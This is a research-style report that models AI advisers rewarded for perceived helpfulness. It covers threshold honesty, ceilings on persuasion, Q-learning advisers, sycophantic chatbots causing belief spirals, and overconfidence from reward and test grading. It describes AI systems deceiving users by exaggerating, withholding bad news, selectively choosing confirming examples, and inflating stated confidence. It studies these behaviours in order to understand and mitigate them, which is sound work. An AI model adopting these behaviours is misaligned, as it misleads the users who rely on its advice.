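In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser can exaggerate by any amount, and even a tiny bias gives it a reason to exaggerate slightly. If the shopper can spend only in steps of $5, a small bias does no harm. An adviser that would like her to spend $2 too much has no reason to lie, because honest advice leaves her $2 below the amount it wants, while exaggerating by one step would put her $3 above it. The bias matters only when it exceeds half a step, or $2.50.

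With the two-feature blender, the shopper's only options are to buy or not to buy, which is as coarse as a choice can be. The present author gave the adviser in that example a mixed reward:

(1 − λ) × realised welfare + λ × perceived gain.

As before, the adviser may state only one feature, the perceived gain is 0.5 for a good feature and 0 for a flaw, and a blender is worth 2 with both features and −1 otherwise.

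Honest advice here means stating a flaw whenever there is one, so that the shopper buys only perfect blenders. The test is a noisy blender that crushes ice. If the adviser mentions the noise, she doesn't buy, and its reward is 0. If it mentions the ice, she buys and loses 1, and its reward is

0.5λ − (1 − λ),

which is positive only if λ exceeds 2/3. Below that point the shopper gains 0.5 on average, exactly as she would from a fully aligned adviser. Above it the adviser mentions a good feature whenever it can. Her gain falls to 0, or to 0.25 if the adviser always mentions the same feature in a tie and she knows which.

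A developer who raised λ in steps would get no warning. Tests at λ = 0.3 and λ = 0.6 would show no harm to users, but a test at λ = 0.7 could show that the benefit had disappeared.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. If a perfect blender is worth g, the adviser stays honest up to λ = 2/(g + 1), which is 0.8 when g is 1.5 and about 0.57 when g is 2.5. The threshold falls as g rises because a half-truth then raises the shopper's hopes more. If a perfect blender is worth 2 and a flawed one −d, the threshold is 2d/(2 + d). This ranges from 0.5 to 1 across the values of d for which the shopper would not buy without advice but a credulous one would buy after hearing of one good feature. In a shop with many products, the adviser would begin hiding the mildest flaws at λ = 0.5 and worse ones as λ rose, so the average harm would grow gradually even though each product had a sharp threshold.

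λ is hard to estimate for real chatbots. Meta gave its predictor of users' heart reactions a weight of at most 0.3 in the reward, but that does not mean that λ is 0.3, because most of the remaining reward came from annotators, who also judge an answer before anyone has acted on it.

### Two outcomes from the same reward

Below the threshold, honest advice is one equilibrium, but there is another in which the shopper ignores the adviser and never buys. Nothing the adviser says can then affect her welfare, but mentioning a good feature still earns it 0.5λ. For any λ above 0, it therefore strictly prefers to mention a good feature whenever there is one. If it splits ties evenly, buying when it mentions a good feature is again worth 0 to her, so she has no reason to start listening. She gains nothing, although honest advice under the same reward could have given her 0.5.

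With these exact payoffs, the second equilibrium is fragile because the shopper is indifferent between ignoring the adviser and following it. If a perfect blender were worth slightly more than 2, she would prefer to buy, and the equilibrium would disappear. If the blender were worth less than 2, she would strictly prefer to ignore the adviser, and the equilibrium would be robust.

Both sides would rather be in the honest equilibrium whenever λ is below 2/3. The adviser's average reward there is 0.5 − 0.375λ, compared with 0.375λ when the shopper ignores it. But neither can move them there by changing alone. A credulous shopper never gets stuck in this way. She buys whenever she hears of a good feature, which means that misleading her has a cost for the adviser, so below the threshold it is honest with her. In this case suspicion can turn a slightly misaligned adviser into a useless one. (These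 results are also the present author's.)

Communication can be useless in equilibrium even with no gap between reward and welfare. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which sender and receiver both earn 1 if the receiver's choice matches the state and 0 otherwise. Like the example of the professor's letters, this game has a babbling equilibrium, in which both earn only 0.5 on average. Crawford and Sobel's model has an equilibrium for every number of ranges from one up to the maximum, and the equilibrium with one range is also babbling.

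There are some reasons to expect the better outcomes. Crawford and Sobel show that, before the adviser learns the state, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges. Gordon (2011), in *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk*, considers two sides that start near an equilibrium and keep responding optimally to each other. Under some conditions they return to only one equilibrium, and with an upward bias it is the one with the most ranges. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* adds that a small cost of sending messages that differs between senders can make informative communication the only outcome.

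### A ceiling on what the user can learn

These results concern advisers whose aims mostly match the user's. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask how much a user can still learn from an adviser with a one-sided aim. The state is a string of n bits, each 0 or 1. The user guesses every bit and earns 1 for each correct guess, while the adviser earns 1 for each bit the user guesses to be 1, whether or not it is. The adviser is like a salesman who wants a shopper to believe that a blender has every feature, while the shopper wants to know which features it has. This is a Bayesian persuasion model, so the user knows the adviser's rule for choosing what to say.

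If the features are independent, the user learns nothing of value. When each feature is present 40% of the time, the adviser can use the shop's trick from the earlier example of Bayesian persuasion on each one, falsely claiming that it is present just rarely enough that the user still believes the claim. She is then right about each feature 60% of the time, the same as if she had no advice and always guessed that it was absent.

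Correlated bits make the trick harder, because a message that misleads the user about one bit may inform her about another. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-bit case in which she gets 3.1 bits right on average without advice and 3.9 with it, a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26. They also prove that the factor can never exceed 3/2.

The proof uses a limit on the total points the adviser and user can earn. On a bit that is truly 1, a guess of 1 earns each of them a point, but on a bit that is truly 0, only one of them can earn a point. Beyond a certain level, any further points for the adviser therefore reduce what the user can earn. The adviser can always score well by drawing a second, fictitious state at random and telling the user that the truth is one of the two, without saying which. She is then willing to guess 1 wherever either state has a 1. An optimal scheme earns the adviser at least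 as much, so the user's score improves by at most half of the gap between her unaided score and a perfect one.

The paper's title refers to guarantees, but the 3/2 bound guarantees the user nothing. It is a ceiling on her benefit, and even the six-bit figure assumes that the adviser picks whichever of its equally good schemes suits her best. All she can count on is doing no worse than without advice, and only because she knows the adviser's rule. The contrast with Crawford and Sobel's adviser is still informative. With a bias of 0.01 that adviser removes 96% of the user's loss, whereas an adviser that wants a yes on every feature can remove at most 50%. (A single adviser faces no competition here, and competition could improve matters.)

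### Advisers that learn by trial and error

An equilibrium describes where two parties might settle, but training may not take them there. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) puts a reinforcement learner into Crawford and Sobel's model as the adviser. It uses Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how much reward each message has brought in each state and favours the messages that have brought the most. It occasionally sends a random message. The user always knows the adviser's current rule and responds optimally to it, rather than learning by trial and error.

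When the adviser's reward matches the user's welfare, the adviser reliably learns to inform the user, even if its messages carry no information at first. If it happens to use one message slightly more often in a certain state, the user's response to that message moves slightly towards that state. The message then earns more reward in that state and less in distant ones, so the adviser learns to use it more selectively. In simulations with 21 possible states, the learned advice achieved between 98.0% and 99.7% of the greatest possible benefit. It never reached 100% because random experiments make the user cautious about extreme messages, and the adviser learns to exaggerate in response.

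When the bias is more than half the distance between neighbouring states, learning never settles, and Calvano and colleagues prove that the adviser does not converge to any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. In their simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the adviser uses shared messages for the highest states. For lower states, its messages are close to exact, but their meanings keep changing. In each state, the adviser starts to send the message for a higher state, and the user adjusts. Eventually the adviser sends the message that once marked the lowest state only when it experiments at random, so the user learns almost nothing from that message and responds with a middling choice. The adviser then starts using it for states near the middle, and the cycle continues.

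This shifting language gives both sides better results than the best equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* calls Crawford and Sobel's result "a hard limit that no architecture can exceed", but the simulations suggest that the limit applies only to advisers and users who reach an equilibrium. The simulations are also hard to reconcile with Gordon's argument for the equilibrium with the most ranges. That argument assumes that each side responds fully to the other in turn, whereas Calvano and colleagues' adviser changes a little at a time and keeps experimenting.

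The user benefits only because she always knows what the messages currently mean. Calvano and colleagues report similar results for users who have to learn the adviser's rule but do so faster than the adviser changes it. They conjecture that users who adapt more slowly than the adviser would learn less, and that communication might even collapse. A shopper who buys a blender once a decade would surely adapt more slowly. Their results also create a dilemma for a developer who doesn't know whether the adviser is biased. Reducing the adviser's experimentation very slowly nearly always leads it to reveal everything when its interests match the user's, but eventually lowers the adviser's payoff when they differ.

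### Language models in the Crawford–Sobel game

Language models do not learn this game from scratch, so Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, tested how eight of them play it. They told each model the state, its bias and both sides' payoffs, and asked for one short message to the user. They used a bias of 0 and the first four biases in the table above, with 200 states for each. They wrote a neutral version of the prompt, one telling the model to maximise its own payoff, one telling it that honesty was important, and others with hints about the equilibrium. Across all versions, they collected 39,569 messages.

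The models revealed far more than the equilibrium predicts. The study measures this on a scale from 0, for messages that say nothing about the state, to 1, for messages that identify it:

| Bias b | Most informative equilibrium | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

As the theory predicts, a larger bias made the messages less informative, but the models typically stated the true number plus their bias instead of switching to ranges. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the stated numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. The prompts made little difference, and the 99.5% includes replies to the prompt that asked for honesty. The averages omit Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its replies.

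The models' departure from the equilibrium was not necessarily a mistake, because the user in this experiment was a statistical program fitted to each model's messages to recover the state from them. The fitted program subtracted the bias, so the adviser's loss from an exact report was only b². Reporting ranges would have added the user's own loss to that. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many ranges the equilibrium has, the models' losses rose in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

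With the same hint, some models could produce the equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84–99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65–80%. Two other reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3, did so in 20–64%, while the four models without extended reasoning almost never did. The successful models may have recalled a textbook formula instead of working out the answer. When the hint gave an impossible number of ranges, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly ignored it and stated the true ones, in 9–35% of its messages. These percentages come from the text of the messages. The team first used the statistical program, but it misread replies such as "Interval 7" as the number 7, which made GPT-5.5 look almost uninformative.

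The study's title overstates the advisers' honesty by calling them truthful. A model that says 0.52 when the state is 0.40 has made a false statement, which is harmless only if the user knows to subtract the bias of 0.12. If she takes the statement at face value, she chooses the action that maximises the adviser's payoff, so adding the bias is also the best strategy against a credulous user. By the present author's calculation, she then loses 0.0144 on average. This is less than half of the 0.0352 she would lose in equilibrium, but a user who subtracts the bias loses nothing. The benchmark cannot show whether a model adds its bias to exploit credulous users or to follow the payoff rule transparently, because the program that plays the user always corrects for the bias.

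People in similar experiments also depart from the equilibrium. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) summarises studies in which human senders reveal more than theory predicts and receivers trust them too much, even when the receivers know the senders' incentives. If chatbot users behave like those receivers, the face-value calculation describes their situation better than the statistical program does.

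The experiment gave the models a bias in the prompt, as a shop might in its instructions to an assistant. When a bias comes from training on ratings, no one states it, so the user does not know how much to discount the advice, and the model may not be able to tell her.

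## Advice tilted towards what the user hopes to hear

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser's bias is fixed and has the same direction for everyone. An adviser rewarded for perceived helpfulness has a bias that varies with the user, because how helpful an answer seems depends on what she already believes and what she would like to be true. A shopper who badly wants a cheap blender and one who distrusts cheap blenders would rate the same answer differently.

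Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI that has more information than the person it advises about a fact that matters to her. The AI's objective includes both accuracy and her perceived welfare, so it tilts its advice towards what she would like to believe. Their main result is that the tilt matters most when people's wishes diverge from their beliefs and least when the two agree, which goes against the usual worry about echo chambers. In *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), an article for general readers, Egorov describes the people at risk as "torn between what they think is right and what they prefer to be right", and thinks they are probably also the most likely to consult an AI.

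### A voter who hopes for a small tax rise

The present author built a small model to show how results like these can arise. Its equations are not Egorov and Sonin's. A voter asks a chatbot how much extra tax each household must pay to repair her city's bridges. She believes that the answer is about $50 a year, with a standard deviation of $20, and hopes that it is $20. The adviser knows the true figure ω and states a figure m. She takes in the stated figure with an error of about $10, because the answer is wordy and hedged. (All the uncertainty follows the normal bell curve.) The adviser tries to make this sum as small as possible:

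(1 − λ)(m − ω)² + λ(x − w)²

The first term penalises inaccuracy. In the second, x is the figure she believes on average after reading the answer, and w is the figure she hopes for. She feels better off the closer x is to w. Let λ be 0.5.

A credulous voter takes the stated figure as an honest estimate. It is more precise than her own, so she moves 80% of the way towards it. The adviser's best message is then

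m = 35.4 + 0.61(ω − 50).

If the true figure is $50, the adviser says $35.40 and the user then believes it is about $38. If the true figure is $10 higher, the figure the adviser reports rises by only $6.10. The penalty for disappointing the user grows faster the further her belief moves from her hope, so the adviser understates the figure by more when the news is worse. Egorov and Sonin describe such messages as less responsive to the state, which here is the true figure.

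Another voter might also believe $50 but hope for $80, perhaps because she wants the city to spend more. She would hear $64.60 and then believe about $62. The two voters started with the same belief and asked about the same bridges, but they now disagree by $23. Egorov and Sonin find the same kind of polarisation among people who underestimate the adviser's incentive and so mistake political accommodation for information.

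A sophisticated voter knows the adviser's rule and corrects for it. In equilibrium the message to her is

m = 20 + 0.5(ω − 50).

She expects to hear $20 when the truth is $50, so when she hears $20, she concludes that the truth is $50. The tilt is now $30, about twice what the credulous voter gets, and it has no effect on her average belief. The adviser would not benefit from dropping it, because she would add $30 to an honest answer too.

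The user removes the tilt, but she cannot restore the lost responsiveness. She knows that the message moves by only 50 cents when the true value moves by a dollar, but when she scales the message up to compensate, she also scales up her error in reading it. If she could read the message exactly, she would lose nothing from a responsiveness of 0.5.

The table gives each voter's typical error after the tilted advice. It is $20 without advice and $8.90 with an honest adviser.

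| She hopes for | Credulous voter's error | Sophisticated voter's error |
|---|---|---|
| $50, the figure she believes | $13.00 | $14.10 |
| $20 | $17.50 | $14.10 |
| $0 | $23.40 | $14.10 |

The credulous voter who hopes for no tax rise would do better without the adviser. But when hope and belief agree, she does slightly better than the sophisticated voter. The sophisticated voter adjusts her beliefs more for each dollar in the message, which gives the adviser more incentive to hold back bad news. Her error would be only $12.70 if she read the messages meant for credulous voters. Egorov and Sonin similarly conclude that greater sophistication can improve interpretation and still worsen communication.

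Sophistication can also produce the extreme messages that Egorov warns about. If the true figure is $30, the sophisticated voter hears $10, which is lower than both that and the figure she hopes for.

In both models, people who know more about the subject get better advice. If the credulous voter's own estimate had a standard deviation of $10 instead of $20, she would move only halfway towards the stated figure. The adviser would then gain less by misleading her, so its responsiveness would rise from 0.61 to 0.8 and the tilt would fall from $14.60 to $12.

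The two models differ on whether advice is more informative when beliefs and wishes agree. According to Egorov and Sonin, it is both more informative and less tilted. In the tax example, the tilt disappears on average, but the responsiveness stays the same.

### Measuring the tilt without knowing the truth

This distortion is hard to test for on political questions, because researchers often don't know the right answer and cannot change it. Egorov and Sonin show that researchers can still infer the adviser's responsiveness by independently varying the preferences and beliefs that users state.

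The tax example suggests why this works. Suppose the true figure, the voter's belief and her hope all rise by $10. The problem is the same as before except that every figure is $10 higher, so the message must also rise by $10. A researcher can measure two parts of that rise directly. If only her stated hope goes up by $10, the message to the credulous voter rises by $4.90. If only her stated belief goes up by $10, the message falls by about $1, because the adviser pulls harder against a belief that is further from her hope. The true figure must account for the remaining $6.10, which gives the responsiveness of 0.61. (The calculation assumes that the message changes in proportion to each input, which a real chatbot's answers may not do.)

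### Agreement mistaken for evidence

An adviser may also slant its answers towards what the user already believes, even when the user does not hope it is true. In 2006, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed that a news outlet that wants a reputation for accuracy will slant its reports towards its readers' existing beliefs. Readers who cannot check a story judge the outlet partly by whether the story sounds plausible to them. Canice Prendergast described a similar problem inside firms in his 1993 theory of "yes men". A manager who judges her subordinates' reports against her own opinion gives them a reason to guess that opinion and repeat it. People who rate chatbot answers they cannot check are in much the same position as the readers and the manager.

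*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models how such agreement affects a user who treats it as evidence. The user starts with some evidence and a probability for each hypothesis, picks a hypothesis at random according to those probabilities, and tells the chatbot her guess. An unbiased chatbot ignores the guess and replies with an example drawn from the world, while a sycophantic one replies with an example drawn as if the guess were true. She treats either reply as independent evidence and updates by Bayes' rule, so she can be misled without any wishful thinking.

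Their experiment used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and tries to work out the rule behind them. In Batista and Griffiths's version, the rule is that all three numbers are even. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player gives a 60% chance to "even numbers that go up by two" and a 40% chance to "any even numbers". Suppose also that one in five sequences of even numbers goes up by two. She tells the chatbot her first guess, and it offers 8-10-12. Her new probability for the wrong rule is

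(0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.6 / 0.68 = 88%.

After another such example it is 97%. Four times out of five, an unbiased chatbot would have shown her something like 12-4-30, which refutes the guess at once.

A player who guesses the correct rule fares better. The sycophantic chatbot then draws from all even sequences, and four times out of five she sees one that rules out the narrower rule. Across many players, 68% see a sequence that goes up by two, and the probability they give the wrong rule rises to 88%. For the other 32%, it falls to 0. The average is therefore 0.68 × 0.88, or 60%, the same as at the start. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general. The conversation makes individual users more certain without moving them as a group any closer to the truth. If it went on long enough in this example, 60% of the players would become certain of the wrong rule.

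In the experiment, 557 people recruited online played three rounds with GPT-5.1. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first, and the chatbot supplied the sequences for the other two rounds. In each round, participants stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
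| With no instructions on choosing them | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The gap between the chatbot without instructions and the random list is large and unlikely to be due to chance. There is weaker evidence that contradicting people's guesses helped them find the rule, since the difference between 8.4% and 14.1% could easily be due to chance. The confidence figures also need some care, because 16% of the random-list group gave no final rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Still, most people who saw random sequences had not found the rule by the end, so they were right to be unsure.

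A fifth group played with a chatbot that was told to praise them enthusiastically but was not told which sequences to choose. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the uninstructed chatbot. This suggests that the choice of examples misled people more than flattery did. The sequences chosen to fit a participant's guess all followed the hidden rule too, so choosing them was also a case of selective disclosure.

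The experiment does not show that training on ratings made GPT-5.1 choose confirming examples. Batista and Griffiths mention that possibility, but also suggest that a model may treat a stated guess as a request to verify it, or may continue in a way that fits what the user has said. They also note that the task was abstract and participants had little at stake. People may hold on to their political or social beliefs more firmly than to a guess about three numbers, though models may also be more likely to avoid giving offence there.

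### How a conversation can spiral

A user's belief can also shape the chatbot's next answer, which then shapes her belief. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which people became highly confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulate how this could happen.

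The simulated user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, and starts out 50% confident that they are. In the simulation, they are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, picking "safe" or "dangerous" with probabilities that match her current belief. The chatbot then looks at two facts, such as the day's headlines. Each is reassuring with probability 3/5, but if vaccines were dangerous the probability would be 2/5. An impartial chatbot reports one of the facts at random. A sycophantic one makes whichever claim, true or not, will most increase her belief in the opinion she has just voiced. The chatbot is sycophantic in a proportion π of its replies and impartial in the rest. It does not plan to convince her of anything beyond the current round.

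Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure that vaccines were dangerous. When the user believes that the chatbot is impartial, this almost never happens at π = 0. The rate is already significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reaches 50% at π = 1, when the replies no longer depend on the facts and the user's first opinion determines which way her belief moves. A chatbot that makes random claims regardless of her opinion also misleads some users, but significantly fewer.

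### Restricting the chatbot to true facts

Chandra and colleagues then stopped the chatbot from making false claims, so it could please the user only by choosing the more agreeable of its two facts. The user went wrong less often, but the error rate still rose with π and was again significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot at π = 0.1.

The present author calculated that at π = 1, with two facts to choose from, the chatbot reports an alarming one 64% of the time when the user says that vaccines are dangerous, and a reassuring one 84% of the time when she says that they are safe. If her belief in their safety is 50%, these tendencies cancel out and she hears reassuring facts 60% of the time, as she would from an impartial chatbot. As she grows more doubtful, she voices doubt more often, and once her belief falls below about 29%, most of the true facts she hears are alarming.

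Each fact multiplies or divides her odds on the falsehood by 1.5, so she becomes 99% sure of it once she has heard 12 more alarming facts than reassuring ones. In an endless conversation, this would happen to about 15% of users of the sycophantic chatbot and 0.8% of users of the impartial one.

The calculation depends on how the user asks her questions. If she said "safe" half the time and "dangerous" the other half, whatever she believed, she would hear reassuring facts 0.5 × 84% + 0.5 × 36% = 60% of the time throughout the conversation. The risk would then fall back to 0.8%, even if she still thought the chatbot was impartial. Asking for the case on each side in turn would protect her about as well, provided the chatbot could not tell which side she favoured.

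### Warning the user

The other remedy that Chandra and colleagues tested was to warn users. An informed user knows how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies, but not π, how often it picks them that way. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, and learns about π and vaccines at the same time. She goes wrong much less often than the unsuspecting user, but if the chatbot can lie, her risk is still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5. Her risk declines from 0.6 upwards, because she soon notices the sycophancy when a chatbot nearly always agrees with her.

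When the chatbot may state only true facts, the informed user's risk is significantly raised at every value of π from 0.2 upwards. She is also more vulnerable to this chatbot than to one that lies. Chandra and colleagues suggest that sycophancy leaves weaker statistical evidence when the chatbot selects real facts than when it invents them.

The "ideal Bayesians" of the title are therefore two different users. The unsuspecting user applies Bayes' rule correctly to a false assumption about the chatbot. The informed user's assumptions are correct, which limits how often she can go badly wrong. If she starts at 50% and has a correct model of her source, the probability that she ever becomes 99% sure of a falsehood is at most 1/99, or about 1%. The present author derived this limit from a standard result about likelihood ratios. It applies to her average risk across all the values of π she considers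 possible, so the risk at a particular value could be higher.

Chandra and colleagues point out that a risk of this size still matters when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. But in their model, most of the danger comes from the false belief that the chatbot is impartial, and a warning would remove most of it. Real users may benefit less from a warning. Two people whose cases the paper describes came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling. The paper also cites studies in which some people noticed the sycophancy and thought it valid or even desirable.

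The warning does not change the chatbot's behaviour in this model either. The chatbot still chooses replies that would please an unsuspecting user, as a chatbot trained on other people's ratings might. In Egorov and Sonin's model, the adviser adjusts to the user's sophistication, so greater sophistication can make its messages worse. If developers began to collect ratings mainly from wary users, Egorov and Sonin's model might become the more accurate of the two.

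The size of the danger also depends on π. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements of 50% to 70% for leading models, as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Batista and Griffiths add that these measurements came from medical and mathematical questions, where models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. A model does little harm by giving way to a user who is right, so the 50% to 70% range probably overstates the risk on questions of that kind.

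### When sycophantic advice still informs

The puzzle and the simulation both leave out the possibility that a chatbot agrees with the user while telling her something she had not thought of. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a moderately sycophantic chatbot made people's choices less polarised and their answers to objective questions more accurate. The study suggests that the chatbot raised considerations people would otherwise have neglected, and that some users may have adjusted for its sycophancy.

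An adviser that puts some weight on accuracy can help in this way. In the tax example, even the credulous voter who hopes for $20 has a typical error of $17.50 after the tilted advice, compared with $20 without it. Batista and Griffiths's sycophantic chatbot cannot reduce error like this, because it draws every example from the user's own guess.

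## Why the adviser overstates its confidence

The adviser in the tax example shifted a figure towards the one the voter hoped for. An adviser can also please a user by sounding surer than it is. Suppose a shopper asks whether a repair kit will fix her old blender. The kit leaves her 1 unit better off if it works and 1 unit worse off if it doesn't, and the adviser's evidence gives it a 55% chance of working. If the adviser says 55%, she expects to gain 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. If it says 90%, she expects to gain 0.80. She buys the kit either way, so her average outcome is the same, but the second answer seems eight times as helpful.

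Stating a higher probability than the evidence supports is confidence inflation. An adviser rewarded only for perceived helpfulness would always claim certainty, so the present author added a penalty for inaccuracy. Let p be the probability that the adviser's evidence supports and q the one it states. The reward is

λ(2q − 1) − (1 − λ)(q − p)².

The first term is the gain a credulous user expects from the kit. Each small increase in q adds to it at a constant rate of 2λ. The cost of the same increase is 2(1 − λ)(q − p), which starts at zero and grows with the exaggeration. The two balance at

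q = p + λ/(1 − λ),

or at 1 if the sum is higher than that. A λ of 0.1 adds 11 percentage points, a λ of 0.2 adds 25, and at 0.5 the adviser claims certainty about everything. With the two-feature blender, the adviser stayed honest until λ reached 2/3, because its only alternative to honesty was a large deception. Here it can exaggerate slightly at almost no cost, so any λ above 0 produces some inflation.

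The developer can't observe p, but it can record the outcome as 1 if the kit works and 0 if not, and penalise the squared distance between q and the outcome. This penalty is the Brier score, which meteorologists use to grade forecasts. On average it equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p), and since the second part doesn't depend on q, the best report is still q = p.

The formula also penalises the adviser for discouraging news, because 2q − 1 is negative when q is below 50%. A shopper who hears such a figure doesn't buy, so it may be more natural to count her expected gain as zero. In that version, which is also the author's, an adviser with a λ of 0.2 is accurate about any kit with less than a 37.5% chance and adds 25 percentage points to the rest. The shoppers harmed are those offered kits with a chance between 37.5% and 50%, who should refuse but hear figures of 62.5% to 75% and buy.

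### What a careful reader can correct

A sophisticated user who knows that λ is 0.2 can recover the adviser's estimate by subtracting 25 points, unless the adviser reports certainty. It reports certainty for every estimate of 75% or more, so she cannot tell a kit with a 76% chance of working from one that is sure to work. If all estimates are equally common, those reported as certain average 87.5%.

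This calculation assumes that the people whose ratings train the adviser take its figures at face value. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the receiver knows that the sender has a reason to exaggerate and that exaggerating is costly. Senders still exaggerate, and however high the cost, those with the best news all use the highest messages. This report's own calculation applies the idea to the repair kit, again with a λ of 0.2 and all estimates equally common. In equilibrium, the adviser reports every estimate above about 60% as certain. A wary rater reads "certain" as 80%, so an adviser whose evidence supports 65% still gains by claiming certainty.

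A careful reader therefore learns more from an adviser trained on credulous raters. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006) reach a related result in *Naive audience and communication bias* for cheap talk with a receiver who may naively believe the message. The sender's language is inflated and the receiver's action is biased, but the sender conveys more information than when the receiver is certain to be strategic.

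### Three sources of overconfidence

Training for approval may be one reason language models overstate their confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models favour answers that state high confidence. The researchers used prompts with a better and a worse answer, and added a random confidence score to each answer, either from 0 to 3 or from 7 to 10. When two copies of the same answer differed only in their scores, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when both were copies of the worse answer. When the worse answer had the high score and the better answer had the low one, the reward models picked the worse answer far more often than they did without scores.

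Leng and colleagues also asked two small models for their confidence before and after preference training. The scores were spread across the scale before training and clustered near the top afterwards. This fits the formula, but it doesn't prove that human raters like high numbers. Leng and colleagues point out that the preference data behind reward models rarely include explicit confidence scores. The reward models may have generalised from raters' liking for an assured tone, or they may associate high scores with good answers.

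Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put more of the blame on tests. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit. They also asked a model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

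Developers use test scores to choose between models, so they may select the habit of guessing even when they don't train for it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate.

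Grading of this kind explains why a model answers when it should decline. It does not directly explain why the model would say it is 95% sure, because a grader that checks only the answer ignores the stated number. But a reward that ignores the number also does nothing to keep it accurate. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on correctness alone and then asked how sure it was. Its answers were right 63% of the time. By this report's estimate from the published errors, it claimed almost complete certainty on practically every question, and its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

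A third possibility is that models learn overconfidence from human writing. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, tested five models on newly generated yes-or-no questions they were unlikely to have seen in training. The models overestimated their accuracy by 20% (OpenAI's o1) to 60% (GPT-3.5). People who answered a sample of the same questions were right 66% of the time and thought they were right 70% of the time.

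This bias differs in size and pattern between models and people, which suggests that models didn't simply copy it. People who were completely sure were right only 81% of the time, but those who said they were 50% sure were right slightly more than half the time. The models became more biased as they became less sure. For GPT-4o and o1, a 10-point drop in stated confidence went with a drop of about 25 points in accuracy. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model can't notice what its training data left out, whereas a person asked about Roman history can at least recognise that she knows little about it. A simpler reason may also be that people often don't write down answers they doubt, so training text could overstate how confident people are.

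### Telling the sources apart

Researchers can test where a model's overconfidence comes from by asking it the same questions at successive stages of training. Overconfidence inherited from text should be present before any reward training. Overconfidence caused by grading should grow when the developer rewards correct answers, and overconfidence caused by seeking approval should grow when the developer also rewards answers that people prefer.

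Evidence is mixed on whether the adviser's overconfidence predates reward training. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims it rates as 70% likely are true. They also argue that good calibration is a natural result of learning to predict text. This is evidence against the model having inherited its overconfidence from earlier training. But the chart covers the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to the options A to D, and a user sees only what the model writes about its confidence.

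On that measure, Damani and colleagues' model was already badly overconfident before reward training. It answered 40% of the main test questions correctly, but its average stated confidence was about 93%. Training on correctness raised that average to about 100%. Both averages are this report's estimates from the published errors, and they assume that the model was overconfident at every level. Accuracy rose by more, to 63%, so the model became less overconfident on these questions, though its confidence was still 37 points too high. On other subjects, training made the model more confident but hardly changed its accuracy, and the gap between its confidence and accuracy grew from 40 points to 46. The model is small and differs from GPT-4, but the two results are compatible, because a model could learn accurate odds from text and still learn to talk about them as confidently as people do.

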